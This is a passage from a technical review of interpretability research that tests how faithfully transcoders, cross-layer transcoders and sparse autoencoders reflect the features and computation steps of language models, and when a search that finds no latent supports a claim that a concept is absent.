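$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}-J_{\mathrm{TC}}\rVert_F^2 .$$

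This sums the squared differences of all entries, which gives 6 in the example. Computing full Jacobians for a layer with thousands of dimensions would take a lot of computation, but the sum equals, up to a constant, the average of $\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v-J_{\mathrm{TC}}v\rVert^2$ over random vectors $v$, which takes little to estimate. With this extra term, the latent for $p$ disappeared, although the latents for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

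One limitation of the method is that a transcoder could lower the new penalty by using latents with large weights and very negative biases. These latents would change the Jacobian while being barely active, so they would add little to an L1 penalty. The tanh penalty reduces this problem.

Superposition is harder to deal with. Suppose a feature uses ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other features. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for it and nine weak ones for the other things those neurons represent. A surrogate that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce the weak components too, so the match should be less than perfect, but it is unclear how close it should be. Existing transcoders are far from a perfect match. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between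 the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. Olah describes his results as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in them.

### A missing step

A per-layer transcoder has to predict the true output of every layer from that layer's true input, which limits how far its method can differ from the network's. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have more freedom, because a latent in an early layer can write directly to later ones. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show what can go wrong, using a network that computes

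$$(a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b)\ \mathrm{AND}\ (c\ \mathrm{XOR}\ d).$$

Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. They set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned}
n_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & n_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\
n_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & n_4&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).
\end{aligned}$$

The second layer has one neuron, which gives the answer:

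$$\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4-1).$$

| Inputs $a,b,c,d$ | Active neurons in layer 1 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | $n_1$ and $n_3$ | 2 | 1 (true) |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | $n_1$ | 1 | 0 (false) |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | none | 0 | 0 (false) |

A CLT with 32 JumpReLU latents per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but no latent in its second layer was ever active. Eight latents in the first layer produced all the outputs by acting as a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four input combinations that make the expression true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activate when one of the pairs is equal, and cancel the corresponding outputs.

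None of the eight latents computes the same function as any of the network's five neurons. A search for a second-layer latent representing "both pairs differ" would find nothing, although the network computes exactly that in its second layer. An attribution graph would show the answer coming directly from the inputs, but in the real network the second layer computes it from the first layer's output, and blocking that connection breaks the calculation. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network also had perfect reconstruction, but it kept the second step. Its second-layer latents took only the four intermediate values as input and were active only when the expression was true.

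### Why extra decoders are cheap

The lookup table has an advantage under the CLT's training loss because it needs active latents only in the first layer, with extra decoder vectors that write to the second. A two-step solution needs an active latent in each layer when the expression is true.

Those extra decoder vectors add little to the sparsity penalty because it uses the length of all of a latent's decoder vectors concatenated. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{4}=2$, so a penalty proportional to length is twice as large as for one vector, not four times. The tanh penalty increases even less. With $c=4$ and an activation of 1, it is $\tanh(4)\approx 0.999$ for one decoder vector and $\tanh(8)\approx 1.000$ for four, while a second active latent would add another 0.999. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so extra decoder vectors don't count toward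 its limit.

A lookup table usually needs far more units than a calculation in steps, so the number of latents might prevent a surrogate from using one. The difference is small with two pairs of inputs. With ten pairs, the same two-step design would need 21 neurons, but a table would need a latent for each of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations that make the expression true. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger problems. However, a surrogate for a language model may have millions of latents, and it needs entries only for combinations that are common in its training text. Lange and colleagues also report signs that CLTs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 shift computation towards early layers.

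### Objections and proposed fixes

In an online discussion of the work, one commenter asked to see inputs on which the CLT gives wrong answers, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The commenter thought an unfaithful surrogate matters only if it wrongly predicts behaviour on new inputs. The researchers replied that the test was interesting but that faithfulness requires more than correct outputs. For example, two programs could both multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools.

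The first step of the commenter's test is easy to do by hand. At $a=2$, $b=-1$, $c=d=1$, the first neuron has the value 2, so the network outputs 1 even though $c$ and $d$ are equal. A lookup table trained on the 16 original inputs need not do the same. Both sides are partly right about absence claims. The surrogate's wrong answers matter if the aim is to predict what the network will do on unseen inputs. But someone who searches the surrogate for an intermediate concept will miss it even if all the outputs are right.

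Another commenter argued that a single layer can compute this function, so a one-layer account might be good enough. The researchers answered that the real network takes two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to show how the network solved the task. The commenter also thought the researchers' Gemma example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the training loss encourages such omissions, and that they were working on more cases.

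They suggest several changes to training:

- Add up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors separately, so that four cost four times as much as one.
- Let each latent write only to nearby layers. In a network with 80 layers, a limit of five layers would also cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400.
- Penalise large differences between layers in the number of active latents, though this could force latents into a layer that does very little.
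- Reward latents whose activations follow those of real neurons in the same layer.

They considered the first change the most promising but had not tried it. A third commenter had tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3, and saw little difference in how active latents were spread across layers. The change also made the constant in the tanh penalty harder to set. The experiment was informal, but it suggests that correcting the penalty on decoder vectors may not be enough.

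### Transcoders and SAEs on known neurons

Hand-built networks don't process language, so a closer test case is the five-layer language model that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained on short children's stories in *Sparse Transformer* and designed to have readable neurons. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at a token can contribute to the output. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines when it is active, and a value vector, which it adds to the output. On an automated test of interpretability where guessing scores 0.5, the neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

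They then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer's MLP output, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. For each true value vector, they computed the cosine similarity to the closest decoder vector, then averaged the results.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised error | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Average best match to the true value vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |

The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its match was 52.6% better. It also did better with 4 or 16 active latents and with two other sparsity methods. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because an SAE can reconstruct the output in a way that has little to do with how the MLP block produced it, which is harder for a transcoder because it must predict the output from the input. Much of the evidence on missed features comes from SAEs, so transcoders may do somewhat better than that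 evidence suggests.

The transcoder had the same form as the MLP block, the right number of latents and the right number active, so a perfect solution existed. Its error was only 1%, but its average match was still far from perfect, at 0.709. This average doesn't show how many neurons were matched well. Every neuron could have a fairly good match, or about 60% could have a perfect match while the rest match no better than chance. Chance here is about 0.24, the best match to any given vector expected among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions.

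Surrogates with no sparsity constraint also fail to recover all the original units. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary MLPs to copy an MLP from Gemma 3 4B. A copy of the same width reproduced 72.6% of the original neurons, with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.023. A copy one-eighth as wide reproduced only 0.9% of them, although its FVU was still only 0.152.

### Recovering known directions

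The simplest tests use no network. Researchers choose a list of feature directions, add up random combinations of them to make artificial activations, and train an SAE on the result. The linear representation hypothesis then holds exactly, and the researchers know which features the SAE should find.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only three features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

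In a more realistic test, feature frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If they were exactly the most common ones, TopK would have recovered features active on at least one sample in about 1,100, and the other designs, at about 8%, only those active on at least one in 35. A feature as rare as the borough concept in the earlier calculations, at one token in 100,000, would be far below both cutoffs.

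Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with a plain L1 penalty on 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, with an FVU of roughly 0.001 or less. No SAE recovered all 256 features, where recovery meant a separate latent for each one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. In the best of the ten settings, an average of 3.6% of features had such a latent. None of the SAEs merged two features into one latent either, which theory predicts for features that occur together. Training for twice as long made no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it, and 3,300 further SAEs with a more usual training method also produced no full recovery. (A third of these had only 128 latents, so they could not have succeeded.)

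These SAEs were hardly sparse, which helps explain their near-perfect reconstruction. On average, at most about eight features were active at a time, but many of the SAEs had more than 100 active latents. Any 64 independent directions are enough to reconstruct every vector in 64 dimensions. The largest penalty was 0.01, which is tiny compared with feature strengths of 1 to 2. The result shows that low error without real sparsity is very weak evidence of recovery, but it may not apply to TopK or JumpReLU surrogates, which have far fewer active latents.

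### The wrong number of active latents

Making an SAE too sparse causes a different problem. Its latents can mix features that tend to occur together, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe in *Sparse but Wrong*. Suppose a borough feature and a council feature have length 1 and are at right angles. Half the texts have only the borough feature, the other half have both, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. A latent that points along the borough direction leaves a squared error of 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, or 0.5 on average. A latent that mixes borough and council in the ratio 2 to 1 leaves a squared error of 0.2 on both halves. The mixed latent therefore has a lower loss, although the network has no such feature.

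In the main test, an average of 11 out of 50 features were active at a time. An SAE with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. In an SAE with only five active latents, every latent mixed features together. Its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the true features and also limited to five active latents, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct one. An SAE with 18 active latents also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

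Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when too few latents can be active, training moves an SAE away from the true features even if it starts with them. Raising the number later in training did not fully correct this. They suggest choosing the number that minimizes the average overlap between decoder vectors, since latents that mix features tend to share directions. This method found the right number in the toy tests, and they conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents. The argument depends only on the target and the limit on active latents, so it should also apply to transcoders, but they tested only SAEs.

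### Random baselines on a real model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared trained SAEs with partly random ones, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. One baseline fixes the decoder vectors at random values, and another does the same with the encoder vectors. A third lets training change the decoder vectors, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Scores on reconstruction, interpretability and editing were close to those of the trained SAEs. The best baseline also nearly matched the trained SAEs when a classifier could use only one latent, with an accuracy of 0.69 against 0.72.

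The comparison justifies caution about these tests, but the baselines are less random than they sound. Under the third baseline's rule, a decoder vector can combine 0.8 of its random direction with 0.6 of a real feature's direction, giving it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. This baseline produced the closest scores for reconstruction and editing. When the decoder vectors were completely fixed, explained variance fell from 0.85 to at best 0.57, and the editing score fell from 0.72 to about 0.56, so training does account for some of the performance on these tests.

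### From possible failures to frequent ones

A surrogate for the Boolean network can reproduce every layer perfectly and still leave out a step that the network takes. This one counterexample is enough to show that perfect reconstruction alone cannot support a claim that a network lacks a concept.

We can't infer from these experiments how often such failures happen in large models. In *Sanity Checks*, the share of recovered features ranged from almost none to 99.9% on the same artificial data, depending only on the sparsity method. For the method that recovered 99.9%, the share fell to 43% when the features' frequencies varied. The results also may not carry over to real features, which occur together in complicated patterns, are unknown in number, and may not all be single directions. Lange and colleagues chose a function with only 16 possible inputs, for which a lookup table is unusually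 easy to learn. To estimate a failure rate for a large model, researchers need to start with concepts they already know the model uses and count how many the surrogate misses.

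## Tests of surrogates against real language models

Researchers can't check a language model's surrogate against a list of true features, as they do with small networks. Instead, they can change something in the network and compare the surrogate's response with the network's, look for parts of the network that match individual latents, or retrain the surrogate and see which latents reappear.

### Perturbation tests

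An attribution graph predicts how strongly each latent influences later ones. Ameisen and colleagues tested these predictions on 20 prompts by switching off each latent in the graph and recording how much the later latents changed. Predicted influence and measured effect had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.72. A latent's influence score also predicted how much switching it off changed the model's output, and did so better than its activation or its direct edge to the output.

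Part of this agreement is built into the method. Researchers switch off a latent by changing the MLP outputs along its decoder vectors, and they measure a later latent by projecting the residual stream onto its encoder vector. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on another is almost bound to match the edge in the graph. Indirect effects are more informative. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, switching off A will weaken B in any case, so the test is whether C weakens too. The figure of 0.72 covers both direct and indirect effects.

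A broader test compares the whole local replacement model with the network. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations at one token in both models, for example by strengthening an earlier latent or adding a random direction, and compared the resulting changes layer by layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If $r$ is the network's change, $\hat r$ is the replacement model's, and both have the same length, then

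$$\frac{\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}=2-2\cos(r,\hat r)=2-1.6=0.4 .$$

The two figures therefore fit a response of about the right size in a somewhat wrong direction.

Agreement with the network worsens with depth. The direction drifts gradually, while the size can be very inaccurate, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation denominators, which in the real network would adjust to the change. The largest CLTs were also slightly worse on direction, so lower error on ordinary activations did not make a surrogate respond more like the network. Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarities close to those of CLTs. Their error was smaller one layer after the change but grew slightly faster over several layers.

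The perturbations in Anthropic's case studies mostly had the expected effects, but those tests were easier to pass. The researchers usually changed a group of latents at once, tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. They often had to set latents to negative multiples of their normal activation. In one acronym example, a latent for "say a word with A in second place" had little effect on the output until they multiplied its activation by −5.

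Tests that switch off latents cannot cover a concept that has no latent. Comparing the whole models detects a missed feature, because the feature responds to a change in the real network but stays at its recorded value in the replacement model's error term. However, the resulting mismatch doesn't identify which concept the surrogate lacks.

### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the latents of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the networks they approximate, which were Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These models have gated MLP blocks, in which a neuron multiplies two readings of the input $x$:

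$$a_i=\sigma(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x).$$

The neuron then adds $a_i$ times an output vector to the block's output. It responds roughly to the direction $u_i+g_i$ when $a_i$ is large and positive, and roughly to $u_i-g_i$ when $a_i$ is large and negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units.

They count a latent as a copy of a neuron if its encoder vector is close to one of these two directions and its decoder vector is close to the same neuron's output vector. "Close" usually means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. These copies are a minority of the latents in every transcoder, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other latents.

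Neuron copies make up over half of late-layer latent activity in many transcoders but not all, and their share depends on the threshold and the layers measured. With a threshold of 0.6, at a layer two thirds of the way through each network, it ranges from 38% to 83%. With a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of the layers, it ranges from 14% to 59% and exceeds half in seven of the 13 transcoders.

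Neuron copies also appear in previously studied computations. One earlier group traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in a single MLP block. In a transcoder for that block, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same part of the activation space, 63 of which closely resemble the neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

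Removing only the 63 lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. That doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because removing both groups did far more damage than removing the 63 alone. Perhaps each group can partly make up for the loss of the other.

Another test is whether a surrogate recovers the network's neurons, which the network certainly contains. For 78% of neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 32,000 latents had at least one latent with a similar decoder vector. This share rose to 93% with 256,000 latents and stayed there with a million, so about 7% of neurons had no such latent even when the transcoder had roughly 100 latents per neuron. A neuron need not represent a single concept, but a search of the surrogate would still miss these parts of the network.

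Even if a surrogate has a copy of a neuron, a search may miss the neuron on a given text. In a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer, a typical copy was active only about a third as often as its neuron.

### Which latents match the network's local behaviour

The Jacobian test from the work on small networks also applies here. Each active latent adds the product of its decoder and encoder vectors to the transcoder's Jacobian,

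$$J_{\mathrm{TC}}=\sum_{i\ \mathrm{active}} d_i e_i^\top ,$$

so researchers can split the sum and test each part. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron copies alone accounted for the whole transcoder's cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP block's Jacobian, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. In late layers, an equal number of the network's most active neurons matched the block's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did. Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar results for five other Gemma Scope 2 transcoders.

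They conclude that the remaining latents explain little of the model's local behaviour. The test covers only very small changes to the input, and they did not extend it to TopK transcoders. Olah pointed out that interference between features also makes a perfect match the wrong target, but interference doesn't obviously explain why one group of latents accounts for nearly all of the match.

### Training again with a different seed

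If a latent reflects something in the network, it should reappear when researchers retrain the surrogate with a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders, identical except for the seed, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as stable if the other transcoder in the pair had a latent with similar encoder and decoder vectors (cosine similarity above 0.7 for both).

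| Latents in each transcoder | Stable latents | Stable latents that copy a neuron | Share of activity from stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

The largest transcoders had about 30 times as many latents as the smallest, but only 2.2 times as many stable ones. In a transcoder with a million latents, about 98% had no close match in its twin, and these unmatched latents produced 86% of the activity. SAEs trained on the same layer's MLP output gave a similar result, with only 4.8% of their latents stable. The stable share was 83% among latents that copied a neuron and 1.2% among the rest.

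The match criterion is strict, though, because two latents can be active on much the same texts even if the similarity of their vectors is below 0.7. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate approximate matches, so the concepts that a person could find in the two transcoders may overlap more than these figures suggest.

Some of the instability comes from the random starting values. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 latents, the encoder vectors of latents that copied no neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting vectors. Unrelated vectors in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so many of these latents kept part of their random starting direction.

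Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried starting the encoder vectors near neuron directions. After training, 92% of the latents had an encoder similarity above 0.5 with at least one neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The transcoder reached the same loss, and got there faster. So surrogates that fit equally well can have very different lists of latents, and the loss doesn't show which list is closer to the network's features.

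The instability also depends on the sparsity method. At a width of 262,000, TopK transcoders had about 21,000 stable latents and 14,000 neuron copies. JumpReLU transcoders had 67,000 stable latents, about a third of their roughly 202,000 working latents, but only 13,000 neuron copies. At least 54,000 of their stable latents therefore copied no neuron, which contradicts the paper's broader claim that only neuron copies recur across seeds. Shabalin and Piotrowski report the JumpReLU numbers but leave the explanation to later work.

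### What transcoders add to neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski's data also give some reasons to keep using transcoders. Transcoders have a lower FVU than pruned neurons, and they have latents for specific word pairs that single neurons don't isolate. A neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a latent's, but its weaker ones tend to mix several topics.

For example, Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active, but none represents only that colour. One also responds to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and a third to words that sound like "red", such as "Teddy". One TopK transcoder had two latents whose strongest examples contained only the token "red". A combination of four neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder vector of one of these latents, compared with 0.73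 for the best single neuron. This suggests that the latent combines several ambiguous neurons into a more specific feature.

In the Gemma Scope 2 graph for the same prompt, the latents related to these neurons were all neuron copies, and one of them mixed "red" with "transparent", as its neuron does. Someone looking for a pure "red" latent might therefore find one in the first transcoder's graph and none in the second's. Besides using different sparsity methods, the two transcoders took their input from different points in the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure to what extent the model itself represents the concepts that such latents seem to show.

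The study has other limits. It used base models and mostly English text, and it relied on automated metrics rather than systematic human judgements. It tested different seeds and widths mainly on one layer of one model. All 13 transcoders were for dense networks, which use every neuron in an MLP block on every token. Many of the largest open models instead divide their neurons among "experts" and use only a few experts at a time. The study has only preliminary results for these models.

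### Early layers in cross-layer transcoders

The list of latents also depends on whether the surrogate is per-layer or cross-layer. The researchers whose CLT skipped the Boolean network's second step looked for signs of the same problem in language models. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens and 10,000 latents per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders had about the same number in each layer, even though they were also trained jointly.

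They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using public surrogates of both types. The layers contributed about equally to the model's top prediction with per-layer transcoders, but almost all of the contribution came from the first two layers with the CLT.

This concentration doesn't prove that the CLT is skipping steps. If the network computes a feature early and later layers only reinforce it, a single early latent that writes to all of them is a fair description. The MIT software licence provides a more specific example, in which "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" continues with "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, the researchers found late latents that are active in lists of present-tense verbs. On new prompts, these latents were active in 11 of 20 with such lists and none of 20 without. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a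 similar effect on an invented licence.

The researchers found no counterpart to the verb latents in the CLT. Its graph for the prompt consisted mostly of direct links from latents in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the passage. The per-layer graph instead showed general grammar latents working alongside memorised information. The researchers acknowledge that without ground truth the CLT could be right, and the two surrogates came from different projects. Still, suppressing the verb latents changed the real model's predictions in the expected way on more than one text. This is fairly good evidence that the model uses something like this concept, but a search of the CLT alone would have suggested that it does not.

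Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two open cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found that the more of its output a latent wrote to later layers, the less its encoder vector resembled that of any neuron. The correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the links to later layers are unfaithful. However, a latent could correctly describe what several layers compute together without resembling a neuron in any one of them.

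### A retest of planning in poetry

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Latents for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line of a couplet. Changing those latents changed how the second line ended, but only when the researchers changed them at the line break.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried a similar intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using open CLTs. He suppressed latents for the natural rhyme, strengthened one for a different rhyme, and varied the position and strength of the change. The table shows the highest probability that the injected word reached in five of his seven tests.

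| Model | Latents in the CLT | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 in total | 0.00000005 | 0.48 | about 10 million |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 in total | 0.000001 | 0.85 | about 800,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | 0.0000003 | 0.009 | 33,860 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | 0.0000003 | 0.0000015 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | 0.0000002 | 0.0000008 | 3.8 |

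The ratios vary by more than six orders of magnitude, and Jacopin attributes this to the transcoder. The full range doesn't establish that, because Gemma and Llama had CLTs from one developer and the Qwen models had CLTs from another. The two CLTs for Qwen3-0.6B are a better comparison because he tested them with the same rhyme and target word, and their ratios still differ by a factor of about 6,000.

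The choice of latent also mattered a great deal. With the narrower of those two CLTs, the ratio was only 3.5 when Jacopin injected the top latent for the rhyme group, but 33,860 when he injected the latent closest to the target word, "myself". In the wider CLT, injecting the latent closest to "myself" gave a ratio of only 5.4. The wider CLT apparently had no equally effective latent for that word, although it approximated the same network.

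In every test, the intervention had an effect only at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the model had to produce the rhyme, and had no effect at a line break. Random latents also tended to have the most effect at the end, so the position alone is weak evidence about planning. Jacopin then ended the prompt at the line break and let the models write the whole next line. With one CLT for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the intervention did not redirect the rhyme at the end of the line.

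These results alone could mean either that the models don't plan or that the CLTs lack the relevant latents. Jacopin had chosen latents by the words they promote, which could miss a plan in some other form, so he also tested Gemma 2 2B without a surrogate. He took pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each poem. He then copied the activations at the line break from the first poem into the second, at every layer. The first poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. The difference is not statistically significant.

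The copying test supports a claim of absence better than the CLT searches do, because it doesn't depend on a list of latents. Its result applies to one model and one position, and the test could have missed an effect on fewer than about 1.4% of lines. Jacopin describes planning at the line break as "not recovered" in these models and doesn't claim to refute the result for Claude, which is much larger.

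He also found that earlier code had read the encoder at the wrong point in the layer, so it reported three rhyme latents as active when their true activations were zero. The same kind of mistake could make an active latent look inactive.

### Interpretable latents from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether clearly interpretable latents show that a surrogate has captured what the network learned. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights, which had learned nothing from text.

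The test used 100 latents sampled from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activated the latent. In the larger models, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random networks. In a control that replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, the scores fell to near chance.

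The control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network gives the token "Hackney" the same starting vector each time, and its layers preserve some of that information. An SAE can then learn a latent that activates on "Hackney", which a language model can easily explain. Such a latent does not show that the network has the concept "London borough".

Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from random networks with another measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models their activity stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. The gap in interpretability scores between trained and random networks was also larger for small models, so the scores can still be of some use in some settings.

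The experiment used SAEs, so the exact scores may differ for transcoders. But the scoring method uses only a latent's activations and the texts that produce them, and a transcoder for a random MLP block could also have latents for single tokens. High scores therefore can't show that a surrogate has found the concepts a network learned, let alone all of them.

### When the list of latents changes

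A search that finds no borough latent might have found one with a different seed, width, sparsity method or type of surrogate. Unless researchers have ruled this out, the latent may be missing because of the surrogate they used rather than because the network lacks the concept.

Repeating the search helps if the misses are random. Suppose the network has the borough concept and each surrogate has a one-in-three chance of including a latent for it. That is about the share of working latents that recurred between JumpReLU transcoders. The chance that five independent surrogates all miss the concept is then $(2/3)^5$, or about 13%. If each surrogate had a two-in-three chance of including it, the chance that all five miss would be 0.4%. Nobody knows the right figure for a given concept, and it may well be lower than average for a rare one.

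The misses are also unlikely to be independent. Surrogates trained with different seeds will all tend to omit a concept that adds too little to an MLP block's output to justify a latent, or a step that a CLT can lower its loss by skipping. Varying the width, the sparsity method and the type of surrogate should therefore reveal more than changing the seed alone. Even then, all the surrogates may miss the same concept, for example because it never occurs in their training text.

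## Searching surrogates for concepts the network is known to have

Repeating a search with different surrogates shows whether the result is stable, but not how often all of them miss a concept the network has. To estimate that, researchers can search for concepts the network is known to have and count how often they find no latent for them. These concepts are positive controls, like the samples from patients known to have a disease that a laboratory uses to check a blood test.

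### The London boroughs

The best-known positive control uses the London boroughs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked and could name tens of streets in many of them. They then searched an SAE for a separate latent for each borough, such as Camden or Hackney, rather than a general "London borough" latent. The SAE had about 34 million latents and reconstructed the residual stream halfway through the model. They found a matching latent for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, leaving roughly 13 without one.

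They searched for each concept as follows.

1. Give the model a short prompt that names the concept, and record which latents are active at the last token.
2. Take the five most active latents and have Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each one responds to.
3. Have a person judge whether any explanation gives the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

The last step requires a fine distinction. If the concept is Richard Feynman, the phrase "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely count as a match, but "mid-20th century physicists, such as Richard Feynman" would not.

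The figure of 60% could be too low, because the search looked at only five of the up to about 300 latents active at a typical token. A borough latent with a vague explanation would also have failed the third step. But the figure could also be too high, because the rule accepted latents that matched only part of a concept.

Claude can list the boroughs, so it must store them somehow, but its middle layer need not have a separate direction for each. The researchers point out that a model can combine several latents to specify one thing. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. So although no latent is labelled for the missing 40% of boroughs, the SAE's reconstruction may still contain the information. A transcoder could also lack latents for boroughs because its MLP block does nothing with their names.

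### How common a concept has to be

The same researchers measured which concepts had a latent. They chose 100 to 200 chemical elements, and similar numbers of cities, animals and foods, using only words with few other common meanings. They counted how often each word occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data, and searched for its latent in three SAEs of different widths. In all four categories, common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually did not.

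| Latents in the SAE | Share dead | Working latents | Frequency at which half of the concepts have a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | slightly below 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

The threshold is close to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of working latents. A concept with frequency $p$ has about an even chance of having a latent when $pN$ is slightly below 1. When the researchers plotted coverage against $pN$, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided.

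This gives a rough idea of which searches are worth attempting. A concept that is active on one token in 100,000 has a $pN$ of 120 in the largest of these SAEs, so it would very probably have a latent. In a dictionary with 32,000 working latents, $pN$ is 0.32, and the concept would more likely than not be missing. With 131,000 working latents, $pN$ is 1.3, and the chance that the concept has a latent is slightly better than even. Many open transcoders have widths in this range. If they follow the same curve, which they may not, the chance of finding a latent for such a concept in one of them is at best slightly better than even.

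Rarer concepts soon require far more compute. Training an SAE takes compute proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. If each latent's concept has to appear a fixed number of times in training, the number of steps must also grow in proportion to the number of latents, so the compute grows with the square of the number of latents. Under the rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require about a billion working latents, 83 times as many as in the largest SAE, and roughly 7,000 times the compute.

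The relation has two limits that matter for absence claims. First, the SAEs' training text was very similar to Claude's, so the researchers couldn't tell which text determines whether a concept gets a latent. If it is the SAE's, adding more examples of a concept to that text might be an easy remedy. Second, they counted only single words. A string search can't count how often a model represents "this reply will deceive the user", so for such concepts $p$ is unknown and the rule gives no estimate.

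### What extra latents are used for

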